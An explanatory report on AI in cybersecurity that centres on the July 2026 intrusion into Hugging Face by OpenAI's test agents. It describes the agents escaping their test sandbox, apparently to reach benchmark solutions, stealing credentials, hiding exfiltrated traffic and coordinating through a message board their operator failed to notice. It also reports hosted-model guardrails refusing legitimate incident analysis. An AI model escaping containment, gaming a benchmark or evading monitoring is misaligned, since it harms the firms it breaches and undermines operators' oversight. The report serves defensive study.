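# Cybersecurity risk in firms that use AI, and whether AI security tools stop intrusions by AI agents

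## How firms use AI, and how AI is used to defend them

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and data from unauthorized people and programs. Firms give AI systems access to their files, software and workflows, which creates new points where an attacker could get in. Many firms also defend themselves with security products that run on AI. An AI-enabled firm is one that has given AI systems this kind of access, including for its own security work.

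AI tools vary greatly in how much access they have. An employee who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot exposes that paragraph. An AI office assistant that searches mail and shared documents can reach far more, and a badly configured one can reach things its user should never see. For example, a security tester found that a company's Copilot assistant gave access to the salaries of all employees. An AI agent has more access still. It is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each step, so it needs accounts and passwords, much as a new employee does.

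Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) report the tester's story in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them, and identified 15 uses for language models in security work. Those in daily use were mostly language tasks: drafting incident reports, summarising published warnings and answering new recruits' questions. Most interviewees did not trust the models with core decisions such as analysing an incident. The researchers recruited only people who already had experience with language models, so the interviews describe practice in fairly willing teams and do not measure how common it is.

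### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first gets in, perhaps through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in internet-facing software. The first machine or account rarely holds much of value, so the intruder then seeks higher privileges, which are rights that an ordinary user lacks. In the next stage, called lateral movement, the intruder spreads to other machines, often using credentials collected along the way. Finally, the intruder copies data out, encrypts it for ransom or breaks something. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes most of this sequence in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing machines, and the intruder took over the underlying node, harvested credentials, moved into several internal clusters over a weekend and reached a limited set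 of internal datasets.

These steps leave traces in telemetry, the logs and event records that a firm's systems send to its security tools. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, for instance, records behaviour on each machine and can block a program or isolate the machine. Detection rules scan the records and raise alerts, most of which are harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible share are confirmed compromises.

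### Five jobs for AI in defence

AI-driven security tools do five main jobs. In each, a tool can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

Anomaly detection scores or flags activity in telemetry that departs from the patterns the system has learned. It misses an intruder whose behaviour looks routine, such as one who logs in with a valid stolen password, and it can miss a method unlike anything in its history. Legitimate work that looks unusual causes false alarms. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the firm's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night resemble data theft. Others objected that an alarm should not depend on chance, as a language model's output partly does, and that a firm cannot feed a language model all of its millions of daily log entries.

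Alert triage means sorting alerts by whether they need action. An AI triage tool looks up records related to each alert, then closes the alert or passes it to a person. An analyst loses a few minutes on a false alarm that the tool passes on, but an attack that it misses may never be reviewed, since nobody has to go back to closed alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, and tested five common ways of organising a language model's work on the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Many of the misses came from searches that found nothing. One approach, in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at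 least one search returned something. The model often closed an alert because of an empty result, which shows only that a particular search found nothing. Asking the model to check its own verdict did not help, and one such procedure corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. That system missed 3.1%. The drop is impressive, but the researchers designed the system around failures they had seen in the same alerts, and all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from web server scanning, which normally precedes entry. The figures are better evidence of how triage fails than of how often current products fail.

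Automatic response acts on a verdict, for example by locking an account, blocking an address or isolating a machine. It can leave an intruder in the network by failing to act, or interrupt the firm's own business by acting wrongly. One analyst in the interviews thought a wrongly locked account was "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day, while a SOC manager worried about cutting off a legitimate partner or a critical server. They had different actions in mind, and the case for automation is much stronger when the action is narrow and easy to undo.

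AI also finds software flaws. It examines source code or a running program and lists suspected weaknesses, sometimes with proposed repairs. A missed flaw stays open to attackers, and a false report wastes developers' time. Models that work alongside conventional code scanners can also err by trusting the scanner too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines this using a distinction from research on human operators, who commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they overlook problems that the aid did not flag. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of weekly sessions in which officials used advanced models to scan public government code, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

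The last job is reconstructing an attack after a firm discovers a break-in. The tool reads the records of what the intruder did and produces a timeline, a list of the credentials touched and an estimate of the harm. Hugging Face ran language models over more than 17,000 recorded events and reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. An omission can leave a stolen credential in use, and a false entry sends staff to investigate decoys or machines that the intruder never reached.

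### Rogue intrusions and attacks by people

In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI deliberately. A rogue AI intrusion is unauthorised access by an AI agent whose operator did not intend it. The Hugging Face case was a rogue intrusion by agents that OpenAI was testing, but Hugging Face could not tell this from its own records. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said the attacker might be using either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

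A firm under intrusion has the same immediate work whether a person is using AI to attack it or an AI agent has gone rogue, but the ways to prevent the two kinds of intrusion differ. Criminal penalties can deter a person who means harm, and refusals and filters on hosted models may block that person's requests. To prevent intrusions by a rogue agent, its operator needs to limit what the agent can do. In The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, Tony Anscombe of ESET, which sells security software, argued that an operator must enforce those limits technically and not rely on instructions that the AI has to interpret.

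### The argument and the opposing case

The argument that firms using AI face new threats consists of three claims: AI systems add access that an attacker can abuse, capable models make attacks faster and cheaper, and AI defences lead people to rely on them while sharing the weaknesses of the models they use.

Government agencies with no product to sell have made the claim about access most plainly. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found that the spread of AI through the country's technology "almost certainly" enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could attack. In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations to work out what could go wrong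 with AI agents before adopting them and to consider simpler ways of handling repetitive work.

Some official assessments of how fast AI attacks would develop have proved too cautious. The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the agency had still detected no attack by fully autonomous systems as of early July 2026, about a week before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. An agent system carried out that intrusion from end to end, though one can dispute whether it was "advanced" in the agency's sense. Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company, told The Straits Times that all ten advanced models in its tests gained entry to simulated systems but were less reliable at later stages, such as getting past EDR software.

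AI defences are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an AI system reads planted text and treats it as an instruction. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* attributes the problem to the technology itself, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. A triage tool is exposed because it has to read logs and emails, some of which an attacker may have written. The people who use AI defences can also weaken them through automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contrary information. The report notes that the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

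Over-reliance on AI drew the highest risk rating in almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews with security staff, and some participants admitted that they did not always check a model's answers. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

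The opposing case is that a firm should use AI to defend against AI, because it holds its own telemetry, knows its own network and can use the same models as an attacker. People who sell such defences often argue this. Gerald Beuchelt, security chief of the software vendor Acronis, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that people cannot keep up with the volume and speed of threats, and Santanu Dutt of the security company Zscaler made much the same point to The Straits Times a year later. Both have a commercial interest in this view, but bodies that sell nothing also support it. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote with the NCSC, sets out ways for defenders to use AI to do more work, faster. The NCSC also plans a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield because, it says, some attack work that once took weeks can now take minutes,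 though it admits "significant delivery challenges" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). Hugging Face, which sells access to AI models and tools but not security software, drew the same lesson from an intrusion into its own systems.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim about knowing the network. A firm's staff may know its network well, but a general-purpose model does not, as the nightly backups showed. Many of the practitioners blamed their own organisations for this, because the relevant data sat in systems that did not work together. Connecting that data to the model would make the defence better informed, but the added access would also make the model a more valuable target.

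Some observers doubt that AI is the main factor in either attack or defence. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, suggests that if attackers and defenders use comparable tools to find flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still contribute. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the Hugging Face intruder's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as familiar. It recommends established defences: credentials that expire quickly, and least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. SANS sells security training, so it also has a commercial interest, though a smaller one in any particular product.

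### Expected loss and four measures

The NCSC appears on both sides of this dispute without contradicting itself, because AI can both add and reduce risk. The net effect is what matters to a firm, and it is usually expressed as expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by its cost.

Take a firm with a 10% chance of a breach this year and a cost of $4 million if one occurs. Its expected loss is 0.10 × $4 million, or $400,000. Suppose it buys an AI tool that contains intrusions faster and cuts the cost to $3 million. The expected loss falls to $300,000. But suppose the tool also needs broad access to the firm's systems, and this raises the chance of a breach to 14%. The expected loss is then $420,000, slightly worse than before, although each breach costs a quarter less. (The figures are invented. The tool stops paying for itself once the chance of a breach passes about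 13.3%, even before counting its price.)

Studies of security tools seldom measure expected loss directly. They report on one of four things, and people often cite a result about one as if it were about another.

Breach probability is the chance that an intrusion succeeds in a given period. Estimating a tool's effect on it requires comparing similar firms with and without the tool, but firms that buy such tools may differ from others in budget and in how often attackers target them. Better detection can also make a firm look less secure, because the firm records breaches it would once have missed.

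Time to detection is the time between an intruder's entry and the firm noticing it. Shortening it limits lateral movement and so tends to lower the cost of a breach, but it does not prevent the entry. Average detection times leave out breaches that nobody has noticed, so a tool that quickly catches obvious intrusions will score well even if it misses the less obvious ones.

Average cost per breach can be misleading even when the accounting is right. A firm with nine breaches at $100,000 each and one at $3 million has an average cost of $390,000. If a tool prevents the nine small ones, the average rises to $3 million while the total falls from $3.9 million to $3 million.

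Analyst speed is how quickly staff get through their work, or how little of it reaches them. It is the easiest of the four to measure but the furthest from expected loss, because a tool can reduce analysts' work by closing alerts about real attacks. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, the approach that sent people the fewest alerts, 8.5% of the total, missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. The redesigned system sent 18.4%, or about 230 alerts, of which some 218 belonged to the attack. Hugging Face's "hours" instead of days is also a measure of speed, and it concerns work that began after the intruder had the credentials. The company's AI-assisted triage first flagged the compromise, which is relevant to time to detection, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much later a conventional system would have flagged it.

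## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI on both sides of an intrusion

Hugging Face was using AI to detect attacks before the July 2026 intrusion, and it used AI afterwards to work out what the intruder had done. The case gives evidence about time to detection and analyst speed in a real attack.

Most of that evidence comes from Hugging Face itself. Eleven days after its first disclosure, the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline by its own staff. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, contributed to the timeline, according to Fortune (2026). The IT company noze, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, calls it the victim's report, detailed enough for others to check but not an outside analysis. Many of the other accounts come from companies that sell security products.

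### From the first action to the disclosure

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the models' usual safety filters for the test. The agents got out of the test environment through a flaw in a server that supplied software packages, then entered Hugging Face's systems through malicious datasets and spread with stolen credentials.

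Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. The company wrote that the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions (quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier on Security, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls this a reasonable reading of the sequence of actions but cautions that it does not prove a human-like motive.

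Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze gives the daily totals:

| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment; takeover of an outside server as a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Low-volume reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry into Hugging Face; administrator rights over several internal clusters |
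| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Movement through the internal network; access to source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, attempts to keep access, cleanup; Hugging Face cuts access |

The worst of the intrusion came on Saturday evening. By 19:53 UTC the agents had full control of one machine. At 21:23 they used a key they had obtained during the intrusion to join that machine to the company's private network. At 22:43 they used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system.

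The agents' last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Simon Willison notes that by the time OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

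### Why the published counts differ

Accounts of the case give its length as four days, four and a half days or two and a half days. The whole campaign ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days, including the two days before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company puts the time inside its own systems at roughly two and a half days, according to timeline extracts reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point after publication.

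Some press reports mixed up the two periods. The agents' 17,600 actions were spread over the whole four and a half days, and the two and a half days were the last part of that time. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) instead says that the agents roamed the internet for over four days before the incident, then spent two and a half days in the company's systems before carrying out the actions. The daily totals show that the second day was the quiet one and the third was the busiest. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) gives a different pattern of two days of reconnaissance, one quiet day and a final day of intense activity. It is summarising a post-mortem compiled with Hugging Face's input by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

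Hugging Face's figures for the number of actions are consistent. It first reported more than 17,000 recorded events, then about 17,600 actions, and its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The company sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, which it also calls clusters, though they are unrelated to clusters of machines. The total includes only the actions it could recover, so the real number may be higher.

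The security company Anzenna points out that 4,914 of the agents' actions took place on the first two days, before the agents had touched Hugging Face. That leaves 12,699 for the last three days, or just over 200 an hour if the agents were inside for 60 hours. Anzenna warns against calculating a detection rate from the total, because Hugging Face's controls could not have reacted to many of the actions.

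OpenAI's technical report describes many agents running on two models and communicating with one another. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a stronger one that it had not. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model was responsible for much of the activity. Hugging Face wrote of "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", and the Washington Examiner wrote of two agents because it was counting the models.

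Hugging Face could hardly have counted the agents from its own records, because they worked through short-lived environments that each started with a fresh identity and no saved files. One agent restarting many times would leave much the same traces as many agents working in parallel. The number of routes the agents can try at once matters more to a defender than the number of agents.

### What the triage system caught, and when

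Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to triage the output of its anomaly detection. It then looks for connections between the remaining signals, since several odd events on related machines are stronger evidence of an intrusion than a single odd event. Hugging Face says the system flagged the compromise by connecting signals in this way.

Vectra AI, which sells detection products, called this the most transferable part of the incident and argued that the individual anomalies would have been noise without it. Vectra wrote this before 27 July, when Hugging Face published a less flattering timeline.

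Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, each of them ambiguous. These tools included software that monitors running programs and the SIEM, a system that collects and searches logs from across the company. According to Anzenna's timeline, Hugging Face's AI security agents combined the signals into "a coherent attack signal", but the system failed to raise the alert's severity and nobody on call received a page. Hugging Face acknowledged that this delayed its response.

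noze reads the same passage differently. In its account the missing step was correlation, and the pieces never came together into a single picture while the attack was running. Anzenna's version fits better with Hugging Face's first disclosure, which credits correlation with finding the intrusion. Both could be partly right if the system connected the signals late. They agree that the alert's severity stayed too low.

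Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, writes for SANS that early warnings were weak partly because the reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. An agent can easily send thousands of such probes. He recommends fake credentials and decoy systems, because an agent has trouble telling them from real ones and an employee has no reason to touch them, so any use of one is a strong sign of an intruder.

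By Anzenna's account, the system at Hugging Face recognised the attack, and the weak point was the rule for deciding when to wake someone. This differs from the failure in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, where language models closed alerts about a real attack.

Based on the published times, the agents were inside for roughly 42 to 62 hours before their last recovered action. They entered on 11 July, at an unknown time before 19:53 UTC, by which point they had control of a machine. Hugging Face's figure of two and a half days implies that they entered in the early hours of that day, a Saturday. The last recovered action came 39 and a half hours after the agents gained administrator rights over several clusters.

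How much it would have helped to page someone promptly depends on when the combined signal appeared, and Anzenna notes that Hugging Face did not give the time. If it appeared on Saturday evening, a responder might have stopped the agents before they reached the source code on Sunday. If it appeared on Monday morning, paging someone would have helped very little, and the main problem would be that detection took two days.

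The intrusion also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face announced that a severe alert now pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", though it does not blame the weekend in its disclosure.

Hugging Face's system still did better than no detection at all. The company found and contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact. This matters because a victim cannot count on a rogue agent's operator to notice and warn it. But "AI caught it" means only that AI found the intruder first, and the agents had administrator rights for well over a day before anyone stopped them.

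### Rebuilding the attack from its logs

Once the team had begun to remove the intruding agents, it needed to know what they had done. Reading their 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used its own language-model agents, which rebuilt the timeline, extracted traces that would identify the intruder elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity.

While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside server the agents had used as a base. It could match these to Hugging Face's platform records to see both the commands and their effects. Few victims get a copy of the attacker's logs, so another firm with the same AI tools might not work nearly as fast.

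Decoding the agents' traffic was the hardest part. The agents had split, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, and a first automated scan of the captured data found few secrets. When the team reproduced the agents' encoding scheme, it recovered about four times as many, mostly access tokens. noze stresses that the traffic had been in the logs all along but nobody could read it. A firm that had stopped after the first scan would have found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets and might have left the rest in use. Hugging Face also replaced a wider set of secrets as a precaution, which protects against such gaps.

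Nobody timed a conventional investigation of the same logs to test the company's claim that the reconstruction took hours instead of days, and nobody has published an error rate for it. The claim also covers only part of the work. Three days after cutting access, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. The detailed timeline appeared two weeks after the cut-off, and the company was still correcting it on 30 July. In one correction, it stated that an unknown third party had set up the outside server and that the benchmark's maintainers were not involved.

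Even with AI analysis, responders also had to be cautious. The agents had left behind fragments of benchmark code and long generated text, and Lee reports that responders could not distinguish some of the code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee argues that rebuilding should come before trying to reconstruct every step of the intrusion, since investigators may end up pursuing something the agent made up.

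One outside threat-intelligence team has recovered some of the agents' files from two public repositories that the agents used for storage, according to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media. The team catalogued 544 items and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files with their contents largely intact. The uploads began on the afternoon of 11 July and span about eight and a half hours, a period that coincides with the escalation in Hugging Face's timeline. They cover only a fraction of that day's activity and none of the rest of the campaign.

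### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. To ask a model what an intruder did, an investigator has to include the intruder's commands and malicious code, and a content filter receives the same material whether an attacker or a responder sends it.

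The timeline identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Anzenna quotes a caption that reads, "Guardrails on Opus tripped every time we tried to analyze the attack logs." In its own summary, Anzenna makes the slightly weaker claim that the guardrails refused a large part of the work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The team used it to work out the encoding, decode the hidden files and build a tool for reading the agents' actions. The team preferred this arrangement because the model did not refuse and the attack data, including the credentials in it, never left the company. Hugging Face advised other firms to choose and test such a model before they have an incident.

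Hugging Face added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its experience on to the providers.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately loosened guardrails for the models that attacked, while similar guardrails obstructed the cleanup. This contrast is little evidence of whether guardrails on public services slow criminals down, because OpenAI switched off its own filters in a private test, so the agents never had to get past the ones an outside user would face.

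Sophos, another security vendor, noted that closed models had done the attacking and open-weight models the defending, the reverse of what people had expected. The case soon became part of a policy dispute over open models. On 27 July Nvidia, whose chips run most large models, announced an Open Secure AI Alliance and cited Hugging Face's experience as proof that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Members of the alliance and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

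Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He disputed that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought that where attackers have a strong advantage, it was at least as likely to help them more. He wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a given model raises the risk.

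The case supports a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that Hugging Face needed a capable model that would accept attack data, and an open-weight model met that need at short notice. Programmes that give vetted defenders access to less restricted hosted models could also meet it, though the data would then leave the company's own systems. The triage system had already flagged the intrusion, and the refusals delayed the analysis of the logs, so Help Net Security goes too far in writing that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch to an open-weight model.

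Hugging Face is also an AI company, with the hardware and staff to set up a large model during an emergency. In the comments under its disclosure, one reader asked whether a small firm would get useful analysis from a much smaller model. Another replied that four desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 for this purpose. Neither offered test results, and the number of firms that could follow the company's advice depends heavily on whether either setup would work.

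### What the agents reached

The later accounts show a much wider intrusion than Hugging Face's first disclosure did. The table draws on noze, Anzenna, the extracts on skybrian-links and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Part of the systems | What the agents reached | What held, or what Hugging Face found intact |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark | Other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications and packages |
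| Customer records | Operational data about searches on the dataset server | No other customer records read |
| Internal database | Read access | No writes and no bulk copying in the records examined |
| Credentials | Cloud and cluster credentials; one stored object holding 136 keys | 84 operations against credential and key stores refused |
| Source code | A small set of repositories, with permission to change them | No unauthorised changes found |
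| Cloud account | A view of what it contained | Every attempt to change it refused |
| Published software | None found altered | Software images and packages match the expected versions |

Some accounts make the damage sound smaller. Help Net Security, drawing on the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, mentions three partial datasets, while the timeline lists five. Lee writes that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken, but the five datasets were customer content. Hugging Face first described the datasets as holding answers to the benchmark and later said only that their names and files suggested a connection.

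The reassuring findings have limits as well. The agents had permission to alter source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed its software. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against conflating these two facts, and against taking "no bulk extraction appeared in the reviewed logs" to mean that nothing left the company. The repositories that the threat-intelligence team found did contain stolen files.

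The damage was modest partly because of what the agents were trying to do. Every destructive command they sent to the cloud service was in a trial mode, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. Hugging Face considers this consistent with an objective that rewarded reach and information over disruption. A ransomware gang with administrator rights over several clusters for 39 hours would have had different aims, so the low cost of this breach is weak evidence that AI-assisted detection keeps breach costs low.

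### Ordinary weaknesses and ordinary rules

Elastic, which sells security software, suggests that AI detection was not essential. It matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers can already turn on. These rules detect behaviour such as a data-processing program suddenly starting a command line, a process gathering passwords from where software stores them, or someone using a stolen credential from an unfamiliar location. Such behaviour looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent is responsible.

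Elastic describes the result as a checklist, not a replay of Hugging Face's telemetry, and does not claim to cover every variant the agents tried or to cover agents built specifically to evade its rules. It ran a reconstruction of the attack through one of its products, but with mock data. Writing rules against a published timeline is also much easier than having the right rules switched on beforehand, and Elastic gives no count of the false alarms the rules would raise in a company that runs strangers' datasets all day.

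Elastic is probably right that ordinary rules would have fired, since Hugging Face's conventional tools did produce signals. But there were thousands of weak signals, and the alert that mattered did not get a high enough priority. Elastic's own product for that problem, Attack Discovery, uses a language model to join scattered alerts into a single account of an attack. Elastic's explanation is therefore closer to "AI caught it" than it first appears, because both rely on rules to detect events and on AI to connect them.

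Agents may be easier to recognise than careful human intruders. Elastic and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) both list signs that set them apart, such as repeating an action that had already worked or taking a route that no person would choose. Elastic also lists skilled steps followed by malformed commands, and searches containing the names of benchmark tasks, though an agent with a different goal would not search for those names. Elastic advises using these signs as supporting evidence, not as grounds for automatic blocking.

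The other rival explanation is that misconfigurations did the damage. Immersive Labs' *The robot did it* (2026) calls the intrusion "a fairly ordinary account of weak isolation, over-scoped credentials" and too much room to move once inside. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists seven steps in the attack and argues that none would have been surprising in a security test from 2015. Sophos likewise concludes that security fundamentals still decide the outcome. All three companies sell security products or training, but Hugging Face agrees with their central point, writing that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws.

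noze names three mistakes that turned a foothold into a serious incident. One shared credential had administrator rights everywhere because of an error made when someone set it up. A key for signing identity tokens sat where a compromised program could read it, so the agents could issue valid identities to themselves. A working key to the private network was lying in an environment that ran outside data. With better housekeeping, the same entry would probably have led to a much smaller breach.

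Anzenna's review of each control found that those that held made an action impossible. For example, the cloud service refused every attempt to change it. The controls that failed mostly depended on a person or program making the right judgement, such as how urgent an alert was. Even a control that held could achieve little. When one filter stopped the agents from pointing the dataset system at outside addresses, they turned to two other weaknesses in the same component. Anzenna concludes that the incident does not call for a new category of product, and this opinion is more credible because the company sells products.

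The Cloud Security Alliance partly disagrees, arguing that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Hugging Face's account gives this view some support. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the agents lost almost nothing by failing, and they tried enough approaches to find a path through several independent systems. The successful path was hard to see among the failures. Hugging Face's summary is that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

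These positions conflict less than their proponents suggest. The misconfigurations explain how far the agents got, while the speed and volume of their activity explain why they found the misconfigurations within a weekend and why the warnings were overlooked. A human team might have needed weeks, giving Hugging Face more time to notice but also giving the intruders more time to work quietly. For a firm with limited money, narrowing credentials is the safer investment because it limits an intruder whether or not an alert reaches anyone.

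The agents got in through a system that Hugging Face needs for its AI business. The system processes datasets that anyone can upload, and it ran part of that content as instructions. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that such pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing. Nothing published suggests that the agents got in through the company's AI security tools.

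### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the datasets run code, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials the agents had touched. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Other changes limit what a future intruder could do. The company blocked programs on its clusters from reaching the cloud service that hands out machine credentials, which noze notes it had not done before the incident. It also set stricter rules about which programs its clusters will accept. Anzenna regards such rules as essential, because the agents had gained full control of a machine by starting a program with special privileges, and nothing on the cluster was set to reject it. Further priorities listed in Hugging Face's timeline are strict isolation around evaluations, narrower trust between systems and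 credentials that expire quickly.

The new paging rule is the change most relevant to the lost weekend. Hugging Face says it improved detection and alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder in minutes. That helps only if the system marks the signal as severe, and that step failed in July.

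## Intrusions by AI labs' own agents: who noticed, and when

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Four times since late May, OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools had detected agents doing things their test environment should have prevented. Other labs disclosed similar cases over the summer.

The operator of a rogue AI agent can stop an intrusion by shutting the agent down, and the victim can stop it by closing off the agent's access, but each has to notice first. The table shows when each noticed. The dates for OpenAI's agents come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The Australian dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity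 tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) covers the Anthropic case.

| Victim (operator) | Agents got in | Operator knew | Victim knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it |
| Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | 11 September | OpenAI, while reviewing old activity |
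| OpenAI's own package server (OpenAI) | 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | Same company | A monitoring tool, then staff repairing an outage |
| A customer of the cloud company Modal (OpenAI) | 9 July | Unclear | Modal heard on 13 July | Hugging Face |
| A user of an unnamed storage service (OpenAI) | 9 July | By 20 July | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI triage system and staff |
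| OpenAI's research cluster (OpenAI) | 19 July | 19 July | Same company | A monitoring tool |

These accounts credit an AI-driven security tool with detecting the agents only in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI does not say whether its monitoring tool uses AI. The accounts mention no AI-driven security tool for the other victims, so they cannot show whether one would have helped.

### OpenAI's four alerts

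The agents in OpenAI's tests had no direct internet access, but many could reach Artifactory, a package server that was connected to the internet. Agents later escaped through this server. In May, during training runs for new models, agents began leaving notes for one another on the server, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents found a way to make the server send internet requests for them.

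An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access around late May, but the response failed. By 5 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

Also on 26 May, agents created a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site, using login tokens that the site's users had accidentally exposed online. This was the earliest confirmed case of the agents writing to an outside platform, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events were connected.

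On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym. They also worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

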